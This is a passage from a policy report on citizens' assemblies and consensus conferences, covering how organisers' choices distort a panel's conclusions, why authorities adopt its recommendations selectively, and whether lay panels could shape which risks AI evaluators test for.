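Universities and local governments have held panels much closer to the Danish model than these surveys were. When members made recommendations about testing, they mostly asked for someone to audit AI systems and gave few details about which risks to examine.

In November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 replies to a questionnaire, 177 of them from people willing and able to attend. They drew the members from these 177 by a weighted lottery, which partly corrected for volunteers being better educated than the other respondents.

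The assembly made 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI output, and responsible practices. In the proposal closest to testing, members asked for legislation and an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers met ethical criteria, but they did not say which harms the auditors should look for first. They also asked for a federal AI office and long-term research funding, either of which could support testing but might not.

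Respondents to the questionnaire were most concerned about malicious uses of AI such as hacking (81% were very or extremely concerned) and about deepfakes and disinformation (77%). 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The organisers reported results for six problems, which did not include dependence on AI. The assembly made limiting that dependence part of one of its five main issues, so deliberation allowed people to raise a concern missing from those results.

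American survey participants had put a similar worry first in 2023, but the Swiss members proposed different remedies. They wanted schools, libraries and associations to educate people about AI and help those who became dependent on it. They also wanted more funding for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together. As these proposals show, people can consider a risk important without thinking that a laboratory test is the best response.

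No authority had promised to answer the Swiss proposals. Two members of the national parliament had spoken to the assembly on its first day, but EPFL described the results as a basis for further discussion and said the next steps would include exploring how to use them. Like the Austrian panel on genetic data, the assembly had official contacts but no pending decision to influence.

An assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had a clearer audience for its proposals, since two county council members had sponsored a resolution supporting it. It met over three weekends in spring 2026 to consider how the county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents took part, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number as 40. Organisers probably selected 40 people, some of whom did not attend. One proposal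 received 79% of the vote, which matches 23 of 29 votes but no whole number of votes out of 40.

Members passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. They wanted people to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents whenever they were communicating with an AI system. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for its employees, and not to replace a whole department, failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, it fell one vote short.

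The assembly came closer than the Swiss one to proposing an evaluation agenda. It recommended an oversight board of independent technical experts, residents and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, said the board should classify each of the county's AI systems by risk and work out a strategy for audits and reports. Such a board would give some residents a continuing role in deciding what to check after the assembly had finished.

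Members also discussed how strict an audit should be. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. How many errors to accept is partly a value choice, so residents' views were relevant. But a single limit for every system might not be sensible, because the county uses AI to help staff with both emails and emergency calls, and a mistake matters more during an emergency call.

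The recommendations apply to tools the county uses, such as Microsoft Copilot and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. If a county audit found that a tool made too many mistakes for local use, the county could stop paying for it. The audit would not require an AI developer to test the underlying model for deception or dangerous knowledge. Many local governments would have to impose similar requirements before their purchasing decisions put much pressure on a large developer.

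Before receiving the civic assembly's report, Snohomish County Council members said they would take its recommendations seriously and consider making them law. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's response in July. This recognition confirms that the council received the report, but it is not a decision to create an oversight board or pay for audits. New America's announcement of a November discussion, with both sponsoring council members among the speakers, describes the recommendations but no decision to adopt them.

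Even if the council creates the oversight board, the assembly might not deserve all the credit. In 2025, KNKX and Cascade PBS reported that local officials in Washington were using ChatGPT to write emails, speeches and even policy. Their reporting helped prompt the assembly, and it could have led the council to write AI rules without one. Unless the council had already planned the board, creating it would be a better sign of the assembly's influence than a general disclosure rule, because the news reports alone would have given the council less reason to let residents help classify risks.

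## How can a panel's conclusions be distorted before it reports?

Many distortions arise before discussion starts, when organisers choose the question, decide whom to invite and select the witnesses. During discussion, members may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Researchers and critics have documented such problems in panels on food, energy and the environment. Panels on AI testing could plausibly have the same problems, but this is mostly extrapolation, because the public exercises on AI so far have been surveys or panels on broader policy.

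### How the question limits the answer

Three conferences show how much the choice of question matters. TA-Swiss held a PubliForum on "electricity and society" in May 1998. The French parliament's technology assessment office held a citizens' conference on genetically modified (GM) organisms in farming and food in June 1998, and TA-Swiss held another PubliForum, on genetic engineering and food, in June 1999. *Conferences de consensus et innovation* (Mirenowicz, 2001) compared what the three panels wrote about research.

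The electricity panel's briefing covered ways of generating power, future demand, the coming liberalisation of the market and possible criteria for choosing between technologies. Its members opened their report with the goal of sustainable development and judged each energy source against it. They concluded that neither nuclear power nor fossil fuels were acceptable in the long term. They then looked for ways to help renewable energy compete, including more public money for research.

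The French panel's training was mostly about GM organisms, and the panel set no clear goal in its report. Members supported GM research so that France would not fall behind other countries. They also wanted more studies of the risks and no large-scale release until the results were reassuring. They did not weigh GM crops against other ways of producing food, such as organic farming.

The second Swiss panel had the same organiser as the electricity panel, but its report was much closer to the French one. Mirenowicz therefore concluded that the wording of the subject had mattered more than the organiser. People can make electricity in many ways, so a panel on electricity naturally compares them, whereas a panel on a single technique, such as genetic engineering, tends to discuss how to manage it. Mirenowicz suggested that a conference on "food production and society" would have led members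 to compare farming methods.

Three conferences are not enough to prove this, and the subjects differed in more than their wording. As Mirenowicz acknowledges, thirty years of argument about nuclear power had produced detailed alternatives, while opponents of GM crops mostly offered criticisms. A panel on food production might also have lacked alternatives to compare.

The French case also shows how a panel's question can be narrowed. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, report that in 1996 members of parliament requested a study of genetic knowledge and its uses. The office started work in autumn 1997, after GM crops had become a political problem, and narrowed the subject to farming and food. That November the government announced a public debate and, in the same press release, said it would allow farmers to grow a GM maize. The organisers then gave the panel's teachers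 a list of themes to cover, based on private hearings that Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament in charge, had held with experts.

The panel still had some independence. Its members interrupted their teachers to bring them back to the points the panel cared about. They also called for laws on liability for future harm, which had received little attention in the French debate. But they made no recommendation on patents, a central issue in many other countries.

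An outsider can look for this kind of distortion by comparing the panel's question with earlier versions and checking whether the report considers any alternative to the technology. Conditional approval is not in itself a warning sign. Marris and Joly point out that earlier consensus conferences had typically ended with an analysis of the conditions under which a technology should be developed.

Giving members formal freedom may not solve the problem. In 1999 the government, a research council and Nirex, the company responsible for disposing of radioactive waste, funded a British panel on the subject. Members could choose their own questions and did not have to agree. But according to *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* (Wallace, 2001), they felt responsible for finding a solution to the existing waste, and several disliked hearing from environmental groups that there was none.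 Whether Britain should keep producing nuclear waste remained a side issue. Wallace worked for Greenpeace, which had objected to the remit beforehand, and she relied on informal conversations with members, so her account needs some caution.

A developer that sponsored a panel on AI could narrow the result in the same way by giving members six risks to rank. The organisers of the 2023 survey for OpenAI removed statements they could not act on, and experts on animal transplants defined the problem before any public panel met. Mirenowicz's remedy would be to ask about a service instead of a model. If a panel were asked what people should be able to rely on when they seek medical advice, it could consider wrong answers, privacy and whether a nurse on the telephone would be better.

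A broad question may produce recommendations that no evaluator can carry out. The electricity panel wrote an energy policy, whereas the British nanomedicine workshops probably influenced a funding decision by ranking just six options. A reasonable compromise is to let members add risks to the sponsor's list before they rank it, and to publish every addition the sponsor rejects, with the reason.

### Who accepts the invitation

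Organisers invite people by lottery, but those who accept select themselves. In Austria in 2003, 2.6% of the people invited applied to join the panel on genetic data. In Lausanne in 2025, the organisers of the assembly on AI found willing and available people at about 2.5% of the addresses they wrote to.

Acceptance rates this low can distort a panel considerably. Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, of whom 30% are graduates and 20% are very worried about AI, with worry equally common among graduates and non-graduates. Graduates are twice as likely to accept as non-graduates, and worried people are three times as likely as others.

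| Group | Invited | Acceptance rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried graduates | 600 | 9% | 54 |
| Other graduates | 2,400 | 3% | 72 |
| Worried non-graduates | 1,400 | 4.5% | 63 |
| Other non-graduates | 5,600 | 1.5% | 84 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.7% | 273 |

Graduates are now 46% of the volunteers and worried people are 43%. If the organisers draw 40 members from the volunteers at random, they can expect about 18 graduates and 17 worried people, whereas a panel that mirrored the population would have 12 graduates and 8 worried people.

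Stratification corrects the first of these errors. The organisers reserve 12 seats for graduates and 28 for everyone else, and draw lots within each group. But 43% of the volunteers in each group are worried, so the panel still has about 17 worried members. It now matches the official statistics on education but has twice as many worried people as it should. Stratification would reduce the excess only if worry were linked to education or another characteristic the organisers used to divide the volunteers.

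The education gap is documented in Lausanne, where a weighted lottery only partly corrected it. A gap in attitudes is plausible, and researchers could test for it by comparing the volunteers' answers with those of other respondents on the organisers' questionnaire, which covered concerns about AI. The comparison would still leave out the roughly nine in ten addresses that sent no reply.

The best remedy is to stratify by attitude as well, with targets taken from a good population survey. Paying members and covering childcare would also make it easier for people with little interest in the subject to accept an invitation. Neither step can correct for unmeasured traits, such as confidence in speaking to strangers.

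Organisers can also distort a panel by screening people out. The French committee wanted average citizens with no personal interest in GM crops, and it hired a marketing agency because it feared that newspaper advertisements would attract "submarines" sent by pressure groups. Campaigners distrusted the result, partly because nobody had told them the agency's criteria. A panel on emotional dependence on chatbots might exclude heavy users and bereaved families as biased, and so lose the people who know most about the harm. An open call might attract too many of these people. Outsiders can judge the balance only if the organisers publish how many people they invited, how many accepted, how they selected members, and what the members thought before any briefing.

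### Whom the members hear

Lay members cannot check most technical claims themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Whoever draws up the list of experts therefore has a great deal of influence. In France, the panel had to choose its witnesses from people Le Déaut had already heard. All seven members of the steering committee were researchers or officials, and none represented farmers, companies, consumers or environmental groups.

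The French panel recommended more money for public research, arguing that this would protect research from the influence of multinational companies. Marris and Joly point out that the public-sector scientists who had taught the panel strongly supported this view, so they may have passed on their own interests. However, the panel might have reached the same conclusion with different teachers. The Swiss panel on GM food also wanted public money for research into the risks, and its organisers had taken more care over balance. Their committee of fifteen represented the various interests, and when it could not agree on neutral briefing sheets about health, the environment and the economy, each side wrote its own.

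Panel members can also choose witnesses badly when the choice is theirs. Klüver (2025) lists control over the framing, the information and the witnesses among the main features of a consensus conference. The British panel on radioactive waste had much of this control and chose "independent" consultants over campaigners from either side. According to Wallace, all three consultants who testified on the future of nuclear power supported it. Members were frustrated because nobody had warned them that consultants in this field mostly worked for the nuclear industry. A list of each witness's employers and clients would have been a simple remedy.

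The Danish conference of May 2003 shows that citizens can challenge a powerful group of experts. Its subject was environmental economics, which puts a monetary value on things like clean water so that governments can compare costs and benefits. A new government favoured the approach and had set up an institute to apply it, under the controversial statistician Bjørn Lomborg. Nine of the 19 experts were economists, seven of whom specialised in the environment.

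The panel accepted the method as "a useful practical tool" only if economists stated their uncertainties publicly, specialists from other fields helped design and check the economists' studies, and politicians set the goals. It also criticised economists for treating people as consumers rather than citizens.

Blok traces much of this criticism to two experts who understood the economics but did not share the economists' assumptions. One was a natural scientist who spoke about dangers that nobody had yet thought to look for. The other was an environmental sociologist, who proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate determines how much less a future harm counts than a present one:

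present value = future harm ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

A harm valued at 1 million kroner in 100 years' time counts as about 52,000 kroner today at a discount rate of 3%, about 370,000 at 1%, and the full million at zero. The sociologist knew that a rate of zero would undermine the economists' method. Her proposal drew the economists into a public argument about the right rate, and the panel saw that they disagreed. The panel's statement then listed this disagreement as a weakness.

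The citizens did not overcome expert authority by themselves, however. Parts of the sociologist's presentation reappeared almost word for word in the panel's statement, so members may have shifted their trust from one expert to another. Blok could not attend the panel's private discussions and had to use documents, the public sessions and an interview with the project's coordinator to infer what had persuaded members. The coordinator said members had lost respect for the economists because the economists seemed unable to listen, but some of the economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen.

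Blok recommends choosing experts with varied disciplines, employers and values, and especially "hybrid" experts who can discuss both technical and ethical questions. He also warns against giving technical sessions to one group and ethical sessions to another, because the value judgements inside a technical method then go unnoticed. The 2003 conference partly divided its sessions this way, and the ethics speakers' general objections had less effect than the sociologist's detailed ones.

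In a panel on AI testing, many of the people who know most about an unreleased model would work for its developer. They might disagree about how to measure deception while all accepting the company's view of which harms matter. This failure is plausible but not documented. Blok's case suggests pairing each company witness with a critic who has run such tests but does not depend on the company for money or access, and having them question each other in front of the panel. An outsider could then check the witness list for conflicts of interest and compare the panel's report with each expert's testimony to see whose arguments it included.

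### Pressure to agree

Horst and Irwin use the word "consensusing" for the active pursuit and expectation of agreement. They discuss the danger of it producing a false consensus that is one-dimensional, inauthentic or overtly ideological. Their argument is about political culture, and they do not document panel members pressuring one another.

The rules of some conferences nevertheless make dissent harder. Under the Danish Board's 1999 guidelines, which Marris and Joly quote, panels were to seek the widest possible consensus and allow minority opinions only where there were "very wide differences of opinion". The French organisers avoided the name "consensus conference" because it suggested manipulation, but according to the panel's facilitator, they gave members practically the same instructions. The members then had about 20 hours, overnight, to write their report. Tired people who have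 to produce a joint text by morning have a strong incentive to accept vague wording. Some of the French members still recorded their support for a moratorium on GM crops.

Telling members that they may disagree might not stop them from feeling pressure to agree. Wallace reports that the British panel felt obliged to reach a consensus even though the organisers had said it was unnecessary, and only one member took a minority position. In the laboratory experiment in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 participants decided how to divide real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. *Deliberation in group decisions*, which describes the same design, reports that groups tended towards unanimity even when the rules did not require it. Discussion also made their choices more moderate, but this effect disappeared when people went back to deciding alone, so at least some of the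 moderation seems to have depended on being in a group.

A private vote on each recommendation, after the joint text is finished, would show how much of the agreement is real. Organisers should publish the results along with any minority opinions. If a panel reports unanimous support for every recommendation but doesn't report individual votes, an outsider cannot tell whether its members were convinced or wanted to finish.

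### Do groups become more extreme?

Critics of deliberation also worry about group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to move further in the direction they already favoured because they hear many arguments for their own side and few against it. A panel with too many worried members, like the invented one above, could end up more alarmed than any member was at the start.

Structured discussion seems to reduce the risk that like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to one another. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) describes an experiment that placed people in groups that shared their attitude to a linguistic minority. Some groups talked freely, while others followed deliberative norms. Only the free discussions produced polarisation. Because the groups were assigned to the norms at random, this is good evidence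 that the norms caused the difference. In an earlier experiment on immigration, *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (2015), people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when they deliberated only with one another.

Wider reviews are less reassuring. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of eighty papers, of which about half found more polarisation after deliberation and about half found less. It also argues that the spread of opinion is an incomplete measure because it does not show who changed their mind. Three people might score a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 before a discussion. If their scores afterwards are 4, 5 and 6, they may only have moved towards the middle. If they are 6, 5 and 4, the spread is the same, but the original sceptic now rates the proposal higher than the original supporter does.

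To tell these cases apart, Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of people before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Leaving ties aside, τ is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The researchers applied it to a 2023 deliberative poll on generative AI, hosted by Stanford's online platform with Meta. They compared participants with a control group that answered the same questions twice without briefing or discussion. τ was lower among participants on 93% of the 44 questions, so they changed places more than the controls did. The control group's opinions converged, while the participants' opinions converged on some issues and spread out on others.

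This is evidence against the simplest fear, that discussion only pushes everyone towards the middle or deeper into their existing camps. It does not show that people changed their minds for good reasons. Participants also gave their final answers individually and never had to write a joint report, so the study provides little evidence about the pressure to agree in a consensus conference.

In another of the platform's events, with 617 participants from American colleges and universities, groups moved further towards a position when members voiced more support for it, and the link was stronger when speakers justified what they said. Whether speakers offered new information made no comparable difference. But the researchers counted examples and anecdotes as justification, and a vivid story can persuade people whether or not it is typical. In a panel on AI risks, one member's account of a relative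 who became attached to a chatbot might outweigh a careful estimate of how often that happens. Organisers can reduce this danger by presenting the estimate alongside the story and by mixing people with different initial views in each small group.

### Evidence that a panel cannot see

Secrecy would be a bigger problem for panels on AI than it was for panels on food or electricity, because some of the most important evidence is withheld for security or commercial reasons. METR's staff had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from their November assessment, but members of a lay panel would normally have only the published version.

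If a developer limits what a panel can examine, members might rank a risk too low because the public evidence looks thin, or too high because they suspect the company is hiding something. They might also rely entirely on the developer's own summary. These possibilities follow from how developers already control access, but none of the panels described here provides a documented case. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious if a panel's report makes confident claims about a risk without mentioning what its members could not examine.

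One partial remedy is for the panel to choose an independent specialist to inspect the confidential results and tell members whether the developer's summary is fair. Members still have to trust the specialist, but at least they chose that person themselves. They can also write conditional recommendations. For example, they could say that if a test shows a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, outsiders should repeat the test before the company releases the model. This lets members decide how much caution they want in that situation without seeing the test questions.

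## Why are panel reports ignored or used selectively?

A well-run panel can produce a sound report and still change little, because the authority that receives it usually decides alone what to adopt. Authorities adopt more recommendations than sceptics expect, but they favour those that cost little and fit what officials already want. They often do not have to explain what happened to the rest.

### How often do authorities adopt recommendations?

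The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) reports the most hopeful figures. It covers 289 cases from 1986 to October 2019 in which public authorities consulted randomly selected citizens, but has implementation data for only 55 of them. Authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55 cases, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%.

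These figures are weak evidence of how a typical panel fares. The 76% is 42 of 55 cases. If none of the other 234 authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations, the true share would be 15%, and if all of them had, it would be 96%. The missing cases are probably worse than the known ones, because an authority that acted on a report has more reason to publicise the results than one that shelved it. The OECD also included only cases where decision-makers had agreed to respond, and it acknowledged that it needed more data. By 2023 it had tracked 716 such processes, so the 55 cases are a small share.

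Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, avoided some of this bias by drawing a stratified random sample. They followed 571 proposals from 39 participatory processes that local authorities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. In 2014 they used documents and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to each proposal. They counted a proposal as not implemented if the council had accepted it but done nothing.

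Councils fully implemented 35% of the proposals. They modified or partly implemented about half of the rest, and rejected or abandoned the other half. Three of the 39 processes had no proposals fully implemented, four had all of them, and the other 32 had some but not all.

### Which proposals survive?

Font and colleagues then tested what predicted whether councils implemented a proposal. The proposal's own features mattered most, followed by the kind of process it came from. A town's size, wealth and experience with public participation made no significant difference. The table shows the predicted chance that a council would fully implement a proposal.

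| Feature | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Full support from the governing party and the responsible officials | 46% | 17% |
| Challenge to existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| Origin in participatory budgeting, where residents allocate a set sum | 51% | 30% |

Councils were also about 20 percentage points more likely to reject an expensive proposal than a cheap one. Outside funding lowered the chance of rejection by 15 points. Processes with facilitators, outside experts and good information did better than those with none of these. This may be because good preparation produces better proposals, or because a council that spends money on a process already intends to use the results.

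The results may not fully apply to lay deliberative panels, since the sample also included advisory councils, strategic plans and one-off workshops. Most of the proposals were modest. Font and colleagues warn that they probably overstated adoption, because the worst-organised processes left no records and many of their informants worked for the councils. Judgements about whether a proposal was challenging came mainly from interviews held at least three years after the process. People who knew that a council had dropped a proposal may have been readier to call it challenging, which would exaggerate the link between how challenging a proposal was and whether it was dropped.

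Even so, because official support matters for adoption, adoption alone doesn't show that a panel had influence. Politicians and civil servants fully supported 78% of the proposals. Font and colleagues think councils would probably have carried out many of the successful ones even if no participant had asked for them.

### France's climate convention

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate is a harder test, because President Emmanuel Macron, who announced it in April 2019, promised in advance not to be selective. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery met for seven sessions to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Legal experts helped them draft proposals that could go straight to parliament.

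The convention submitted 149 proposals. Giraudet (2024), who observed the sessions as part of a team of social scientists, reports that 148 of them had the support of at least 85% of the members who voted. The exception was a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways, which received 60%.

Macron's promise was less clear than it sounded. According to *Citizen's Climate Convention*, an analysis by the French think tank Terra Nova, he promised to submit the most successful proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation. The members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat took this to mean that nobody would reword or adapt their proposals first. Even on their reading, he had promised only to pass the proposals on, and parliament could still reject them. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) calls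 the case a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep.

Macron openly rejected three proposals: the speed limit, a levy on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He promised to forward the other 146. But the government then wrote its own climate bill, which contained fewer than half of the convention's proposals when it went to parliament, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government broke the promise, at least as the members understood it, by changing what the proposals said. Leaving proposals out of the bill did not in itself break it, since the government could have carried them out by regulation.

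For example, the convention wanted to make ecocide (severe damage to the environment) a crime, but the government created a lesser offence. It also wanted to ban domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours. After objections from Air France-KLM and some regions, the government lowered the limit to two and a half hours, which spared many more routes. Someone counting adopted proposals could include both measures, even though the people who would have had to change their behaviour most had won a large concession on flights.

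Natura Sciences, a French environmental news site, reports that the members gave the government's handling of the ecocide proposal 2.7 out of 10, and that many felt Macron had broken his word. A source at the environment ministry replied that the low marks were no surprise and that the government had been open about its disagreements on measures such as ecocide. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de membres de la Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2021) records that the parliamentary committee examining the bill did question several members by video that February.

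### How much did France adopt?

People have counted the convention's results in very different ways.

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals that Macron agreed to pass on in June 2020 | 146 of 149 |
| Proposals in the bill before parliament debated it | Fewer than half |
| Measures in the climate and resilience law | 62 |
| Proposals implemented as written by 2025 | 20% |
| Proposals implemented in a modified form by 2025 | 51% |

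The figure of 62 comes from a presentation by Berghmans (2024) on the convention's effect on French climate debate. If each measure corresponded to one proposal, 62 measures would be 42% of the proposals, but a single legal measure can cover several proposals or only part of one. The last two figures come from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which the European Climate Foundation commissioned. They add up to 71%, well above 42%, perhaps partly because the study covers a longer period.

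The 20% figure is the most relevant for judging whether Macron kept his promise, because the members had defined "without a filter" as without changes. The combined 71% is better for judging how far the convention's ideas reached policy. Neither figure shows how much would have happened without the convention, and a longer follow-up gives other causes more time to produce the same policies. The best sign of additional influence is Averchenkova and colleagues' finding that several recommendations had not been part of established political debate before the convention met. It is harder to argue that the government was already planning to act on those.

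Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed recommendations. Subsidies usually cost a government more than rules do, so a government trying only to save money would not favour them. But a ban or a standard puts the cost on particular companies, which can then organise against it. Together with the Spanish findings, this suggests that selective adoption may depend on who would pay as well as how much.

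### What happens after a panel reports?

Panel reports can be ignored partly because nobody has to respond to them. The OECD recommends that authorities commit publicly to a timely response and publish regular progress reports, but this is only guidance. Most panels also meet once and then dissolve, leaving no continuing body to ask what became of the recommendations. The OECD's 2020 report counted only 14 examples of permanent or legally established arrangements.

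Even an elected politician may struggle to get an answer. In *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (Forteza, 2021), a French member of parliament put a citizen's written question to the environment minister about the "without a filter" promise. She renewed it in January 2022, but it lapsed that June, more than a year after she first asked it, because her term had ended.

Reports can also arrive too late, as they did in Dutch and Swiss policy on animal transplants. *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?* (Hennen, 2012) draws on the EUROPTA comparison of 16 exercises to explain when a report gets a response. A response was unlikely if the debate was well advanced, interest groups had taken firm positions and a decision was close, but more likely if politicians were still looking for ideas. The British nanomedicine workshops and NASA's asteroid forums also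 reported shortly before a decision, but officials had not yet settled on an option.

An authority that adopts only the cheap recommendations can still report a high adoption rate. Suppose a panel makes ten recommendations to an AI developer. Eight are small changes, such as clearer warnings, that cost $50,000 each. The other two are long-term studies of whether users become dependent on chatbots, at $3.8 million each. If the company adopts only the eight small changes, it can truthfully announce that it accepted 80% of the panel's recommendations, but it would spend only $400,000, or 5%, of the $8 million needed for all ten. Money is an imperfect measure of importance, since a cheap warning could prevent serious harm, but the adoption rate doesn't reflect the difference in cost at all.

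Opponents have more time than the panel to influence the outcome. Panel members return to their jobs after the final session, while a company or trade association can keep meeting officials through every draft of a bill. The change to the French flight proposal fits this pattern. But a minister may have had their own doubts about the four-hour limit, so the objections alone do not prove that lobbying caused the change.

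Finally, a report may be inconvenient. Hennen points out that independent advice does not serve any particular actor's immediate interests and tends to complicate decisions. An official who wanted a clear mandate but received conditions, minority views and new questions has a reason to quote only the helpful passages.

### Approval without power

An authority can benefit from holding a panel even if it adopts nothing new, because the panel makes its policy look more democratic. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that this happened with the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds and the 2024 panel on AI that Belgium held during its presidency of the EU Council. They observed the panels and concluded that the organisers had aligned the participants' input "by design" with dominant private, economic and political interests. The results largely matched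 existing EU policy, including further investment in new digital technology and partnerships with companies.

The match alone is weak evidence that officials steered the citizens, because members might have heard the case for investment and found it convincing. Similarly, a match between a report and a later law doesn't prove that the citizens influenced the officials. Petit and Oleart's observations of the panels' design are better evidence of steering, though they come from only two events.

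Critics could make a stronger version of this charge against panels that companies sponsor, because the sponsor can write the question, pay the organisers, choose which recommendations to adopt and then advertise that it consulted the public. A chatbot's users cannot vote out the company's management for ignoring a panel, as voters can a government. Panel members also cannot withdraw the approval that their participation seems to imply. So far this argument rests mostly on incentives. OpenAI's reply to the 2023 survey did not name a test, a budget or a date, but the company had promised only to listen and respond.

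Hennen's article is the best-developed reply to such criticism, though he works in technology assessment and is therefore defending his own field. He argues that a panel's job is to help establish what is known and weigh it against people's values and interests, and that critics misjudge panels by expecting them to decide policy. Expert reports rarely have a visible effect on political decisions either, and he sees no reason to hold lay panels to a higher standard. He also thinks panels benefit from being advisory, because members whose conclusions bind nobody can consider a wider range of opinions and demands than a formal approval procedure allows.

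Hennen accepts that a sponsor can manipulate a panel through its choice of topic, members and moderator. He argues that this no more discredits good practice than scientific fraud discredits peer review. He cites a study of seven citizens' juries and conferences on genetically modified food. In every case the citizens departed from what the interested parties had expected, and they wanted stricter regulation than the representatives of science and industry did.

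Hennen's reply works well for a technology assessment office that advises a parliament, because such an office has done its job if members understand a problem better, even if they vote as they would have anyway. It does less to defend Macron, who had promised more than attention, and little to defend a company that sponsors a panel. Hennen observes that many of the exercises critics had studied were "free floating", with unclear assignments and no public institution behind them. He adds that it matters whether a ministry hires a contractor or turns to an institution committed to independence. A company that hires its own contractor is much closer to the cases he does not defend.

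If neither expert committees nor citizen panels usually change decisions, panels are no worse in this respect, but that is no reason to expect a panel to change which AI risks a developer tests.

### How to tell honest rejection from token use

An authority can reject a recommendation in good faith. Font and colleagues note that it may have sound reasons to refuse or alter a proposal, and that explaining them in public then becomes crucial. The French government had at least two respectable reasons. First, Giraudet compared the convention's members with a survey of 1,003 people and found that they were greener than the public, though not really more left-wing. Second, elected lawmakers have their own mandate. A 2021 press file from Météo-France, the national weather service, lists two articles from the newspaper La Croix that take opposite sides on the lawmakers' role. According to one headline,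 a citizens' convention cannot replace the legislator, and according to the other, the government should have passed the report on unchanged.

The first evidence to look for is what the sponsor promised before the panel met, because a sponsor that promised only to listen can reject the recommendations without breaking its word. The second is whether the decision was still open. The OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process* advises authorities to involve citizens only when there is room for them to contribute meaningfully to a decision. If dated drafts show that a company fixed its testing plan before recruiting the panel, the exercise was probably token, even if the company replied politely to the report.

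The reasons for refusal are also informative if outsiders can check them. Suppose a developer declines to test for emotional dependence, saying that nobody has a reliable way to measure it. That explanation is credible if the developer applies the same standard to its other tests, but it looks like a pretext if the developer funds tests for less embarrassing risks that are just as hard to measure.

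A council's response to unwelcome recommendations provides a further check. In the Spanish study, proposals without full official support still had a 17% chance of full implementation. If 20 such proposals each had that chance independently, a council would fully implement none of them only about 2% of the time, so that result would be notable. With five proposals, it would happen about 39% of the time and would mean little. The chances are not fully independent, because one hostile official can block many proposals, but a longer record is still better evidence.

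How the sponsor describes the panel afterwards matters too. In 2014, a panel of 43 residents made 11 recommendations on Melbourne city council's ten-year financial plan, and the council accepted 10. It printed all 11 in the final plan, in the residents' own words, and explained its decision on each, so readers could see what it had turned down and judge the reason. If a company announces how many recommendations it accepted but doesn't publish the ones it rejected, outsiders can't do this.

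## How could a panel be given credible influence over AI evaluation?

An evaluator could give a panel credible influence by promising, before the panel meets, to run a fixed number of tests for it, and by publishing the reasons for refusing any test. None of the current proposals for AI panels described here includes such a promise, because they are mostly about regulation, the pace of development or what AI is for. Software that helps people deliberate could make panels faster and cheaper, but simulating the public would be a poor replacement for involving real people.

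### Who is proposing panels on AI?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has made the most ambitious proposals. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for using randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, published *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), which proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments.

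The September essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. A modest gain in trust can change what everyone does. Suppose a hunter values a share of the stag at 10 and a hare at 3. Staying is better if the chance that everyone else will stay is above 30%. If each of the four other hunters has a 70% chance of staying, the chance that all four stay is only 24% (0.7⁴), so the hunter should leave. If each has an 80% chance, the combined chance rises to 41% and the hunter should stay.

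Landemore argues that companies and governments would slow AI development together if they could verify one another's behaviour and had a witness they all believed. She thinks that evaluators who work for the AI companies, and judge them by thresholds the companies set, cannot reassure a rival. She proposes an assembly of lay people as the witness. Her proposal comes close to involving the assembly in AI testing, because someone would have to check what the companies were doing, but the assembly would consider how fast to develop AI. It is also unclear why the witness should be a group of lay people. A rival government might trust trained inspectors more than citizens who had to rely on what the inspectors told them.

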